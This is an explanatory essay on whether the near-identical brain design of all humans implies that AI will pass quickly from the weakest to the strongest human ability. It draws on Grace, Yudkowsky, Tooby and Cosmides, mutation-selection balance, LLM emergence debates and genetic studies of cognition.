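# Whether a shared brain design makes intelligence easy or hard to build artificially

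## What it means for two brains to share a design

Nearly every human brain has the same parts in the same places. An anatomist comparing the brain of a physicist with that of someone who struggles with arithmetic would find the same regions, cell types and main pathways in both, and would usually be unable to tell which was the physicist's, even though the two people differ enormously in what they can do. This seems to bear on how much work an engineer would need to turn a machine of low ability into one of high ability, and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

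In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that Einstein and a "village idiot" had very nearly the same brain design. Because of this similarity, some writers expect AI to pass quickly from the weakest human level to the strongest. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied that the cleverest people may have better-made copies of the common design. If so, we can learn little from their existence about how hard the design is to improve.

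Grace wrote for AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI development. The group's *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse. Performance is how well a brain or machine does a task, and *design effort* is the work it takes to find a design that reaches a given level of performance. Anyone can see the gap in performance between the physicist and the person who cannot add, but not the gap in design effort, which could be zero or any larger amount.

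### An engine with a fouled plug, a bigger engine and a jet

A *design* is the plan that a brain or machine follows, which consists of its parts, how they connect and, if it learns, how it learns. The word doesn't imply a designer. A piston aircraft engine, for example, has a short plan. *Aircraft Engines*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists the main parts as the crankcase, cylinders, pistons, connecting rods, valves and crankshaft. A spark plug in each cylinder lights a mixture of fuel and air, the burning gas pushes the piston, and the connecting rod and crankshaft turn that push into the rotation that drives the propeller.

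Suppose two such engines leave the same factory and one later develops a fouled spark plug. Aircraft Systems Tech's *Aircraft Engine Spark Plug Inspection and Maintenance* defines fouling as the spark failing to cross the plug's gap, or crossing it only now and then. The engine maker Continental (2025) lists fouled plugs among the causes of low power and uneven running. This is a *difference in execution*: two systems follow the same design, but one has faults, or its makers built or trained it less well. A mechanic can remove this difference by fitting a clean plug.

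Faults can reduce a brain's performance to nothing. Grace's extreme case is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the dead person's level of ability long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was close to the living person's level. A reader objected that dead brains lack the most important feature of live ones, the movement of electrical impulses. Grace agreed, and said the example was meant to show that two brains can look alike in structure and still differ in whatever makes one of them work.

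Two healthy engines can differ in how many cylinders they have. Radial engines, which arrange their cylinders in a ring around the crankcase, have three, five, seven or nine to a row, and the FAA mentions one type with four rows of seven, 28 in all. The difference between that engine and a smaller radial is a *difference in size*, meaning that both follow the same design but one has more of the same parts.

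A jet engine, by contrast, burns fuel in a continuous stream of air, and in the simplest type the exhaust itself pushes the aircraft forward. This matters most at high speed, because propellers lose efficiency above about 400 miles per hour, according to the FAA. Aircraft meant to reach or exceed the speed of sound use turbojets or closely related engines. Cleaning a piston engine's plugs or adding cylinders will not give it this way of producing thrust. This is a *difference in kind*, meaning that one system has a mechanism that the other lacks and could not gain by repair or enlargement.

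Enlarging a machine usually forces some redesign, so a pure difference in size is an idealisation, though a useful one. For example, engines with their cylinders in a single line become harder to cool with air as they grow, so the air-cooled version stayed at low and medium power. Large twin-row radial engines needed more elaborate crankcases than single-row ones.

### The parts of a brain and of an artificial network

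The working cells of a brain are *neurons*, which send electrical and chemical signals to one another. A *synapse* is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next, and much of learning consists of changes in synapse strength. The *neocortex* is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, involved in perception, planning and language. Its six layers are standard in mammals, as *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* points out, and humans share them with mice.

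A *gene* is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a protein or another working molecule. Genes guide the brain's growth but do not specify each synapse, and much of the wiring depends on chance and experience. A *mutation* is a change in the DNA, and parents can pass it to their children. *Natural selection* is the process by which variants that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common, while harmful ones become rarer. Selection acted on mutations over many generations to produce the brain's design.

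Brains that share this plan still differ in size as well as execution, but it is hard to say by how much. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) could find whole-brain neuron counts for only nine people. The counts ranged from about 62 to 95 billion, which is weak support for the 86 billion given in most textbooks. They come from two studies, one of four men and the other of five older women. The two studies' ranges do not overlap, and Goriely suspects that laboratory procedure may explain part of the gap. In the study that recorded brain mass, heavier brains did not consistently have more neurons. The second lightest of the five brains had the most, and the second heaviest had the fewest.

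Neuron counts for the cerebral cortex alone, most of which is neocortex, also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies, and in each the highest count was at least double the lowest. Laboratory mice allow a cleaner comparison. In *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, 19 male mice born in the same week differed 1.63-fold in number of brain neurons but only 1.33-fold in brain mass. So the physicist may have more neurons, fewer faults, better schooling or some mixture of these, and weighing the brain would not show which.

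An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing through it. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples so that the network gets better at some objective, such as naming the object in a picture.

Engineers design some components of an artificial neural network, and training produces the computations that the finished network performs. Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, list three designed components: the objective function, the learning rule and the architecture. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes these as the goal of the system, the way its weights change to serve that goal, and the arrangement of its units. The word *architecture* refers to the plan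 of the network, apart from its size, data and training. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in how many units they have or how well they were trained.

### Why size is the disputed case

A brain with a fault still has the same design, just as an engine with a fouled spark plug is still the same type of engine. Differences in size are harder to classify, because some researchers treat a larger brain or network as more of the same and others hold that a large enough increase produces something new.

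The case that the human brain is "more of the same" rests on cell counts. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises a series of studies in which the human brain, by number of neurons, looks like a proportionally scaled-up primate brain. Our superior abilities might simply reflect the larger number of neurons. The physicist Philip Anderson gave the contrary intuition its slogan in the title of an article, "More is Different". *Emergence* (2025) traces this idea to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, a model scores no better than chance on a task until it reaches a certain scale, and then does well.

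Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the jumps may come from the way researchers measure performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out their argument that scores jump on all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer matches exactly, but improve smoothly on finer measures of the same models. Suppose a task calls for a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰. Even if *p* rises steadily, the exact-match score rises slowly and then sharply, from 0.1% when *p* is 0.5 to about 3% at 0.7 and 60% at 0.95.

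Averages can also mislead by hiding changes that offset each other. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes tasks on which some scores fall and then recover as models grow, while others rise and then fall. The average of the two can stay flat for a long stretch.

The scoring argument does not explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by their size. They found that some abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remained when they used smooth measures. Other explanations need no new principle. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the proposal that larger models are just predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and that further training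 in following instructions explains much of the rest.

If enlarging a system is enough to give it an ability, the difference is one of size, even when the ability appears abruptly. The dispute over whether abilities appear smoothly or abruptly matters for forecasting. An engineer can use small systems to estimate what a large one will do if abilities grow smoothly, but the estimate may be badly wrong if there is a real threshold. In both cases the engineer needs more parts, and possibly more data and money, but not a new invention.

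### Inventing, improving and copying

Calling a brain "easy to reproduce" can mean that it is easy to invent such a design, to repair or enlarge an existing one, or to copy one from a record without understanding it. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence about the others.

Grace observes, using the example of a yard of rocket cars, that a broken machine already contains almost all the design effort that went into a working one. A mechanic can therefore fix an engine by replacing a spark plug without being able to invent the piston engine. AI Impacts notes that breaking a random piece will often make a machine worse, whereas adding a random piece will not make it better. A single good design can thus give rise to a long tail of poor performers with no further invention. Repair can still be hard, however, since no one can restart a dead brain even though nearly the whole design is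 in place.

A machine can be very hard to manufacture even when every engineering student learns its working principle. In 1947 the Soviet Union bought Rolls-Royce Derwent jet engines and their technical documentation from Britain, and went on to produce the Derwent as the RD-500 (Polish Aviation Museum, *Klimow RD-500*). Soviet engineers finished the drawings quickly, but finding a substitute for the heat-resistant British alloy proved much harder. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the growing complexity of military technology has since made imitation harder still. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, whereas China, when they wrote, was struggling to bring its fighters up to American standards.

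With the right kind of record, people can copy a machine that their methods of analysis cannot explain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used such a copy. A team of enthusiasts had removed the casing from the processor chip of an old Atari games console, photographed the silicon, traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists study brains. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found that 1,565 made no difference, another 1,560 were needed for all three games, and a few hundred more mattered only to some games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use, although a careless investigator might have concluded that some were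 specific to *Donkey Kong*. The standard methods of neuroscience did not recover the account of the chip that engineering students learn.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) had based a proposal for copying brains on the same separation. They hypothesize that a copyist needs a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but doesn't need a theory of why the whole brain is intelligent. The chip supports this hypothesis only in part, because its copyists knew exactly how a single transistor responds to its inputs, and nobody has that knowledge for every neuron in a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that it is still unclear which biological details a faithful copy must include, and that the problem of inferring what neurons do from a map of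 their connections is unsolved.

An emulation reproduces the inner workings of a brain at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to match the brain's output. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

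Artificial neural networks are much easier to copy than brains or jet engines, since a trained network is a file of weights that a computer can duplicate exactly, but they too are poorly understood. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that this was still largely true. This complicates an argument Grace made to a reader in 2015, that a good AI design with only broken copies would be strange to find because so many people would be working on it and such faults are easy to fix. Developers must recognise a fault before they can fix it, and they may overlook some if they cannot explain what their networks compute.

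## Ordinary and exceptional people: the argument from a shared brain design

The human range is the span of performance from the weakest person to the strongest. The argument that AI will cross it quickly has four steps.

1. In a species that reproduces sexually, all members have the same complex adaptations. A *complex adaptation* is an evolved mechanism, such as the eye, that needs many genes working together.
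2. All humans therefore have nearly the same brain design.
3. It follows that the distance in design between the least and the most able person is tiny.
4. So an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about biology, and so is step 3 if "distance" means the changes that evolution had to make. Step 4 is a claim about engineering, and it assumes that a short distance for evolution is also a short one for people who build machines. Grace set out the whole argument, including the claim that AI would cross the human band "in a blink", to reject it. Her reply, that people differ in execution, does not refute the first two steps.

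### Why sex favours a single design

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how every human can be genetically unique and yet share one human nature. They start with a car engine, whose parts can vary in four ways. Some variation, such as the colour of the radiator hose, makes no difference to how the engine runs. A small change to one part can make the engine run somewhat better or worse. A drastic change to one part will stop the engine, because the other parts no longer fit. Whole sets of parts can also differ together, as between two car models. An engineer can design a new model with all its changes at once, but random mutations almost never produce a matching set, so natural selection works mostly with small changes to single parts.

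Sexual reproduction breaks up any matching set that does arise. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, a shuffling that geneticists call *recombination*. Suppose that only women carried the thousands of genes for building the female reproductive system, and only men carried the genes for the male one. Their children would inherit an incomplete set of genes for each system. In reality, both sexes carry both sets, apart from the genes on the male Y chromosome. The presence or absence of one gene on that chromosome determines which system the embryo develops.

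Genes that lie close together on a chromosome can stay together for a while despite the shuffling. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a very small number of cooperating genes might be inherited together in this way, but say that nobody had observed it for 20 or more genes.

The human body fits this account. Almost everyone has two lungs, a pancreas and a stomach, connected in the same way, though no two stomachs have exactly the same size and shape. Tooby and Cosmides expect the brain to follow the same pattern because the same evolutionary forces shaped it. This inference from organs that are easier to observe is weaker evidence than a direct finding about brains.

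People nevertheless vary a great deal genetically, and the paper attributes much of this variation to disease. Parasites evolve quickly and adapt to the proteins most common among their hosts, so a person with unusual proteins is harder to infect. Proteins can vary without changing the basic design, just as houses of wood, brick and stone can share a floor plan even though termites can eat only the wooden one. In the brain, varied proteins produce differences of degree in traits such as verbal skill and memory. Tooby and Cosmides compare the result to identical brains that each received 10,000 random microscopic lesions and a few larger ones.

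Evidence that differences in intelligence are heritable does not contradict this. Heritability measures how much of the variation among people comes from their genetic differences. Having two legs at birth has a heritability of zero because almost everyone has two, even though genes specify the number.

### Six genes at ten per cent

Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of the argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). If a mechanism needs six genes, each useless without the others, and each gene occurs independently in one person in ten, then one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six.

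The exact figure depends on what the 10% counts, because people carry two copies of most genes. If a gene makes up 10% of all the copies in the population, and one copy is enough for it to work, then 19% of people have it. About one person in 21,000 would then have all six, so the complete mechanism is still very rare.

Selection depends on how often a gene helps the people who carry it. If 10% of people carry each of the six genes, someone with one of them has the other five only once in 100,000 cases. If the complete mechanism gave its owner 10% more surviving children, the average carrier of one gene would have 0.0001% more, an advantage too small to outweigh chance. The odds of having the other five rise steeply as the genes become more common.

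| Share of people with each gene | Share with all six | Carriers of one gene who have the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 26% | 33% |
| 90% | 53% | 59% |
| 99% | 94% | 95% |

Yudkowsky concludes that complex mechanisms have to evolve gene by gene. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone, then gene B spreads because nearly everyone has A, and so on until the whole species has the set. Members of a species therefore share the same complex mechanisms but can differ in smaller ways, as when one bird has smoother feathers than another though both have wings.

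He suggests that Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common kinds of "smoother feathers" that happened to work well together. If one person in five has each of twelve such variants, about one person in 244 million has them all, and each of that person's children inherits about half. Unlike in the six-gene case, each variant can be useful on its own, so selection can easily make it fairly common. An exceptional person can therefore be extremely rare without having any mechanism that other people lack.

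### Where the genetics is too strict

A reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* objected that gene A need not be nearly universal before gene B can spread. If 20% of people have A, and B does no harm to the rest, selection for B is still a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone had A. For example, if B gives people with A 5% more surviving children, its average advantage across the population is 1%. In a simple model, a gene with a steady 5% advantage takes roughly 190 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, and a gene with a 1% advantage takes about 920, which is slow but within the time evolution has had.

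So Yudkowsky's condition is too strong for a pair of genes. It is closer to the truth for long chains, because the chances of having each partner gene multiply together. A gene that needs five partners, each present in 20% of people, is useful to only one carrier in 3,125. Moreover, as B spreads, A becomes useful to more people and spreads too. The pair still tends to end up in everyone, so the objection changes how a mechanism becomes universal more than it changes the outcome.

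The table above suggests a different weakness. When 90% of people have each gene, nearly half the population still lacks the complete mechanism, so the rule holds only for adaptations that have finished spreading. Another reader wondered whether some innovation connected with logic or science might still be spreading, but could not think of a way to test this. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a few favourable mutations are always spreading, but they expect each to be a single addition to machinery that everyone already has.

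Selection can also keep two variants in a population indefinitely if each does better when it is rare. Predators that look for the most common colour of prey overlook rare colours, which then spread until they are no longer rare. Temperament could work the same way, since an aggressive person may do well among people who back down from fights, and a cautious one among people who never do. One reader proposed that humans have many such personality types and pointed to the gene DRD4. But such examples usually depend on single genes, which Yudkowsky's account already allows to vary. Recombination would still break up a type that depended on dozens of genes found only in some people.

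Switches are a harder case because a shared set of genes does not guarantee a shared brain design. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, and in some species the two look and behave like different animals, even though both have the same genes available. Yudkowsky allows one exception to his rule, the difference between the sexes. Tooby and Cosmides are less strict and accept that a single gene could switch on one of several strategies. But they expect such switches to be rare in personality, because a person who can respond to circumstances will usually do better than one whose strategy was fixed at conception.

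The case against a hidden class of geniuses therefore rests partly on observation. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no evidence for physically distinct human types other than those based on age and sex. Ethnic groups are not distinct types in this sense, because they differ mainly in how common each genetic variant is, and 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups.

These objections weaken the claim from "necessarily universal" to "universal with few exceptions". They allow for differences between people in single genes, in the settings of shared mechanisms and in recent additions to those mechanisms. None makes it likely that Einstein had a mechanism that depends on many genes and that his neighbours lacked, so the claim of a common design mostly holds.

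### Where Einstein belongs on the scale

Yudkowsky illustrates step 3's comparison of distances with two scales of intelligence in *My Childhood Role Model*, also from 2008. The first is the everyday scale, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second is a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, the last two almost touching, and it continues far to the right. He points out that the village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". He considers the distance from the chimpanzee to the village idiot far greater than the distance from the village idiot to Einstein.

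The list of brain parts is weak evidence that the two men are close together. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the post, pointed out that mice have the same three parts, so by that test the distance from mouse to Einstein is also tiny. Recombination is better evidence, because it mixes genes within a species but not between species. Humans and chimpanzees have been accumulating separate mutations for some six or seven million years.

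Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had been reading about fictional planet-sized computers since he was twelve, and Einstein's intelligence seemed modest by comparison, though he admitted that fiction is not evidence.

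Anna Salamon suggested a better explanation in the comments at Overcoming Bias, which was that the scale could measure either design effort or performance. If it measures design effort, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously far larger than the gap between any two humans, because the genetic differences took much longer to evolve. If it measures performance, this is less obvious, particularly on a linear scale of technological achievement. Yudkowsky agreed that the two scales were different but doubted that they would diverge as much as his readers thought.

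He also warned against judging minds by what they have achieved. If one of two identical Einsteins goes to an asylum and the other is free to do physics, the second will look far more intelligent. Anyone who ranks minds by how often they have invented general relativity can make the gap between Einstein and everyone else as large as they like.

Another comment at Overcoming Bias explains how Hofstadter could be right about performance and Yudkowsky about design. Nearly everyone learns a language, recognises objects and works out what other people want without formal teaching, and Einstein had no great advantage in these things. Deliberate reasoning, however, relies on methods that a culture develops over a long time and that each person has to learn. Over years of daily practice, a modest initial advantage can grow into a very large difference in what someone can do.

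Intelligence may also not fit on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, even roughly, from less to more intelligent. An AI might be outstanding at many tasks and still fail at some that seem easy to us. It would then enter the human range at different times for different tasks, and step 4 would need a separate argument for each task.

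### From a short distance to a fast crossing

People have used Yudkowsky's scale to argue that minds far more intelligent than Einstein are possible, and that AI will pass through the human range quickly. *My Childhood Role Model* argues for the first claim and does not forecast speed. *Plenty of room above us* likewise treats the human level as an accident of evolution, set by such things as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through the birth canal. The claim about speed appears in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), which presents the scale as Yudkowsky's correction to how forecasters expect AI progress to look. Yudkowsky later partly backed down on this point.

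The first conclusion doesn't imply the second. Intelligence far greater than Einstein's could be possible, and AI could still take decades to get from the weakest human level to his.

According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds humans in almost every area. The website organism.earth quotes Bostrom as saying that a dumb and a clever person "have nearly indistinguishable minds". This claim is about how far intelligence can exceed the human level, but Bostrom makes it while discussing speed.

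In that discussion, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it (Bostrom's "optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it (his "recalcitrance"). Effort could rise sharply once an AI can do AI research itself. Brundage reports that Bostrom took a fast or moderate rise in intelligence seriously without excluding a slow one. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* explains that the chapter is about how quickly an AI already at human level might become superintelligent. An AI would move from the level of the weakest human to that of the strongest earlier, when human developers may still be doing most of the work.

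Step 4 assumes that improvement is no harder within the human range than below it. In Bostrom's formula, if effort is steady, the time an AI needs to cross a range equals the range's width times its average recalcitrance, divided by the effort. Suppose the human range is a hundredth as wide as the range below it. AI will cross it in a hundredth of the time if improvement is equally hard in both ranges, but the two crossings will take equally long if each unit of improvement is a hundred times harder in the human range. Genetics offers evidence about the width, measured in evolutionary changes, but not about how hard engineers will find each improvement.

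The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, made an informed guess that the difficulty might grow so steeply that AI research runs into "a kind of wall". He speculated that human intelligence may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. If he is right, there may be less room above Einstein than the long line suggests, and progress could slow before an AI gets there.

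The answer also depends on where one places the points on the scale. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains slow and fast takeoffs with an imaginary scale that has chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200, though it warns that IQ does not really work this way. This scale puts Einstein roughly where Hofstadter thought he belonged. An AI that gained points at a constant rate would take more than four times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as from the chimpanzee to the village idiot.

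Yudkowsky told a reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that his rule does not apply to human artefacts, because designers, unlike evolution, can make many coordinated changes at once. Engineers might therefore find the step from chimpanzee to human ability much easier than evolution did, while the step from ordinary to exceptional ability remains hard. An AI may also reach the weakest human level with a design quite unlike a brain, in which case the small genetic differences between people would be no guide to improving it.

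The genetics also does not imply that progress will be fast. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argued that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence grows when evolution or an engineer adds qualitatively different programs and gets them to work together. The economist Robin Hanson, another critic whom Brundage quotes, likewise described intelligence as the use of many good mental modules, with "no one place to improve it". If they are right, builders must solve a long series of separate problems, and the fact that all humans share the finished set of programs does not make any of those problems easier.

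Tooby went further and denied that general intelligence would appear once there were enough transistors or artificial neurons. Large language models are evidence against the strong form of this claim, since they have gained a wide range of abilities as developers made them larger, without anyone writing a separate program for each ability.

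## Harmful mutations: human differences as faults in a common design

If nearly everyone has the same brain design, something else must make people differ so widely in ability. Grace answered in 2015 that some copies of the design work better than others.

### The yard of rocket cars

Grace asks readers to imagine owning a yard full of rocket cars. They all look basically the same, but some can do a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, and it can't yet keep up with the slowest car in the yard. The owner reasons that because the finished cars are so alike, the new one should be racing soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

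The owner has mistaken the slow car for an early stage in the development of the fast one. It may be slow only because its fuel tank is broken. Grace describes the difference between fixing such a car and building the first car that can go faster than two miles per hour as "an afternoon of tinkering vs. two centuries". The broken car already has almost everything that makes a rocket car fast, and the owner knows how to use it. The home-made car may go at the same speed as the broken one, but someone still has to invent the rest of it.

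In the same way, a person with a severe cognitive impairment and an AI that scores equally badly may be at very different distances from a genius. Grace's dead brain is the extreme case, and such cases extend the human range down to zero on every task. AI Impacts adds that the people at the bottom don't seem to be isolated exceptions. Its impression is that even on a task like recognising a cat, people are spread all the way from complete incapacity to the best human performance.

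Grace allows one exception, in a parenthesis. We could learn more from the human range if the harm a single mutation does were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. She gives no example, but the car comparison can be extended to give one. A hole in the fuel tank stops a car, but studying the hole doesn't help anyone speed up a car whose tank is sound. Suppose instead that the slow cars have narrower fuel pipes. If a pipe that is 10% narrower takes 10% off the speed, a pipe that is 10% wider might add 10%, and we could then learn from the slow cars an easy way to improve even the fastest one. Whether the exception applies therefore depends on whether mutations are more like narrow pipes or holes.

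### How many faults a population keeps

Grace also argued that people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard the brain was to design. Copying errors add harmful mutations in every generation, natural selection removes them, and their number settles where the two rates are equal. Geneticists call this mutation-selection balance.

Take one gene, and let *q* be the share of its copies in the population that have a harmful fault. Everyone has two copies, one from each parent. In each generation a fraction *μ* of the working copies mutate, which raises *q* by about *μ* as long as faults are rare. Let *s* be the fraction of surviving children that a person with two faulty copies loses on average, and let *h* be the part of that loss that falls on a person with only one. The product *hs* is then the cost to a carrier. When faults are rare, nearly every faulty copy is in someone whose other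 copy works, so selection removes a fraction *hs* of the faulty copies and lowers *q* by about *hs* × *q*. The frequency stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

*μ* = *hs* × *q*, and therefore *q* = *μ*/(*hs*)

If the fault is rarer than this, mutation adds copies faster than selection removes them, and if it is more common, the reverse happens, so *q* returns to the same level after a disturbance. The formula applies to partly dominant faults, where a single faulty copy does some harm. If only people with two faulty copies are harmed, selection rarely acts on the fault, which settles at the much higher frequency of √(*μ*/*s*).

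Suppose *μ* is 0.00001, or one new fault per 100,000 copies, and *hs* is 0.01, so that a carrier has 1% fewer surviving children. Then *q* is 0.001. If 5,000 genes matter to the brain, each person has 10,000 copies of them, of which about 10 are faulty. The number varies because each child inherits a random half of each parent's copies. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, is the square root of 10, or about 3. Roughly three people in four have between 7 and 13 faults, 3% have four or fewer, and 5% have sixteen or more.

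A simpler calculation gives the same total. Mutation gives one baby in ten a new fault (10,000 × 0.00001), and each fault lasts about 100 generations before selection removes it. The average person therefore has ten faults, nearly all of them inherited.

If each fault lowered a person's IQ by one point, the faults alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, whereas IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. To produce the full 15, each fault would have to lower IQ by nearly 5 points. Only about one person in 22,000 would have no faults, and that person would score about 47 points above the average. Such a person would be a genius of the kind Grace has in mind, with the same design as everyone else but none of the faults.

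The calculation uses the mutation rate, the harm to a carrier and the number of genes. None of these measures how hard the brain was to design or would be to improve. The number of genes comes closest, because a more complicated brain probably needs more genes and so has more places where a harmful mutation can occur. But wide variation would then be a sign of a complicated design, and the argument for fast progress depends on the opposite.

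Bodies vary in the same way. AI Impacts notes that the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast, though their bodies have nearly the same design.

### How much the fact of variation can prove

Suppose someone is unsure whether human intelligence would be easy or hard to improve by design, and then learns that people differ widely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, they should multiply their odds of "easy" against "hard" by this ratio:

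(probability of wide variation if improvement is easy) / (probability of wide variation if improvement is hard)

The numerator cannot be more than 1, so if the denominator is *p*, the ratio is at most 1/*p*. When *p* is 0.8, the ratio is at most 1.25, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to at most 56%. That maximum rises to 67% when *p* is 0.5 and to 91% when *p* is 0.1. If variation is equally likely in both cases, the observation should not change anyone's estimate.

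The human range is therefore strong evidence for "easy" only to someone who thinks people would probably be much alike if intelligence were hard to improve. Grace wrote that the strength of the inference depends on the prior probability that harmful mutations alone can cause wide variation, and that without further knowledge this probability "shouldn't be very low". Illness and unequal schooling would also make people differ if intelligence were hard to improve, so *p* is at least as high as Grace's probability.

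This limit applies to someone who knows only that people differ. Knowing why they differ could justify a stronger conclusion, and AI Impacts gives two examples. If human intelligence were rising quickly because new improvements to the brain's architecture were spreading, such improvements would seem fairly easy to find. If people became much cleverer by using more energy to think, making an artificial mind larger would look promising. Geneticists have learned a good deal since 2015 about why people differ, and harmful mutations of the kind in the worked example are a modest part of the explanation.

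### What rare faults cost, and how few people have them

Geneticists usually count faults by looking for mutations that cut a protein short or change one of its building blocks. An early study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014), tested the idea of a mutation-selection balance for intelligence on 1,596 members of two Scottish birth cohorts, who took cognitive tests at age 11 and again in their seventies. People with more rare variants did not score reliably lower at either age. The count included harmless protein changes as well as damaging ones, which may have hidden an effect.

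*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used a sample almost 300 times larger, with DNA from 454,787 participants in UK Biobank, a research database of British adults. People with more protein-shortening faults had on average spent fewer years in education, reacted more slowly and scored lower on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Faults in eight genes had effects large enough to stand out individually. Four of those genes had effects on the reasoning test, which 159,026 people in the analysis had taken.

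| Gene | Carriers of a fault who took the test | Average effect, in standard deviations | Equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KDM5B* | 79 | −0.55 | −8 |
| *ANKRD12* | 53 | −0.69 | −10 |
| *CACNA1A* | 29 | −0.82 | −12 |
| *RC3H2* | 16 | −1.13 | −17 |

Faults in the gene *KDM5B*, for example, are partly dominant. People with one faulty copy have somewhat lower scores, and people with two can have an inherited intellectual disability.

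The larger effects in the table are probably exaggerated. A gene with only 16 carriers reaches statistical significance only if its estimated effect is very large, so the genes that pass tend to be those whose effects chance has enlarged. In a bigger sample, the estimate for *RC3H2* fell from 1.13 to 0.80 standard deviations, and the one for *ANKRD12* fell from 0.69 to 0.50. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues obtained this sample of 438,285 by predicting scores for UK Biobank members who had never taken the test (*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, 2026). Their predictions, based on 82 other facts about each person, had a correlation of only 0.46 with real scores, so noise in the predictions may explain some of the fall.

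With the larger sample, van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare variants were associated with lower test scores, typically by between a quarter of a standard deviation and a full one. Fourteen of the genes were already known to cause developmental disorders. Faults in the newly discovered genes, taken together, were also associated with lower ability in two groups of children who had taken real tests, so these genes are not just noise. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, also found lower general ability among carriers of damaging variants in genes that tolerate faults badly. None of their 76,783 participants had schizophrenia, so the illness cannot explain the result.

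A single fault can therefore do as much harm as Grace's argument requires, but very few people have one of this size. There are about 2,000 carriers across all 26 genes, fewer than one participant in 200. Even if every carrier had lost a full standard deviation, these faults would account for less than half a per cent of the variance, the usual measure of how much people differ.

Weaker faults in other genes add to this. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, gave each child in a British birth cohort a score for rare damaging variants, with more weight on genes where selection against faults is strong. Their main sample had 6,495 children. In a comparison of early influences on IQ at age 4, these scores explained 1.40% of the variance, premature birth 0.35% and the mother's illness during pregnancy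 0.18%. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare protein-altering variants explain 1% of the variance in adults.

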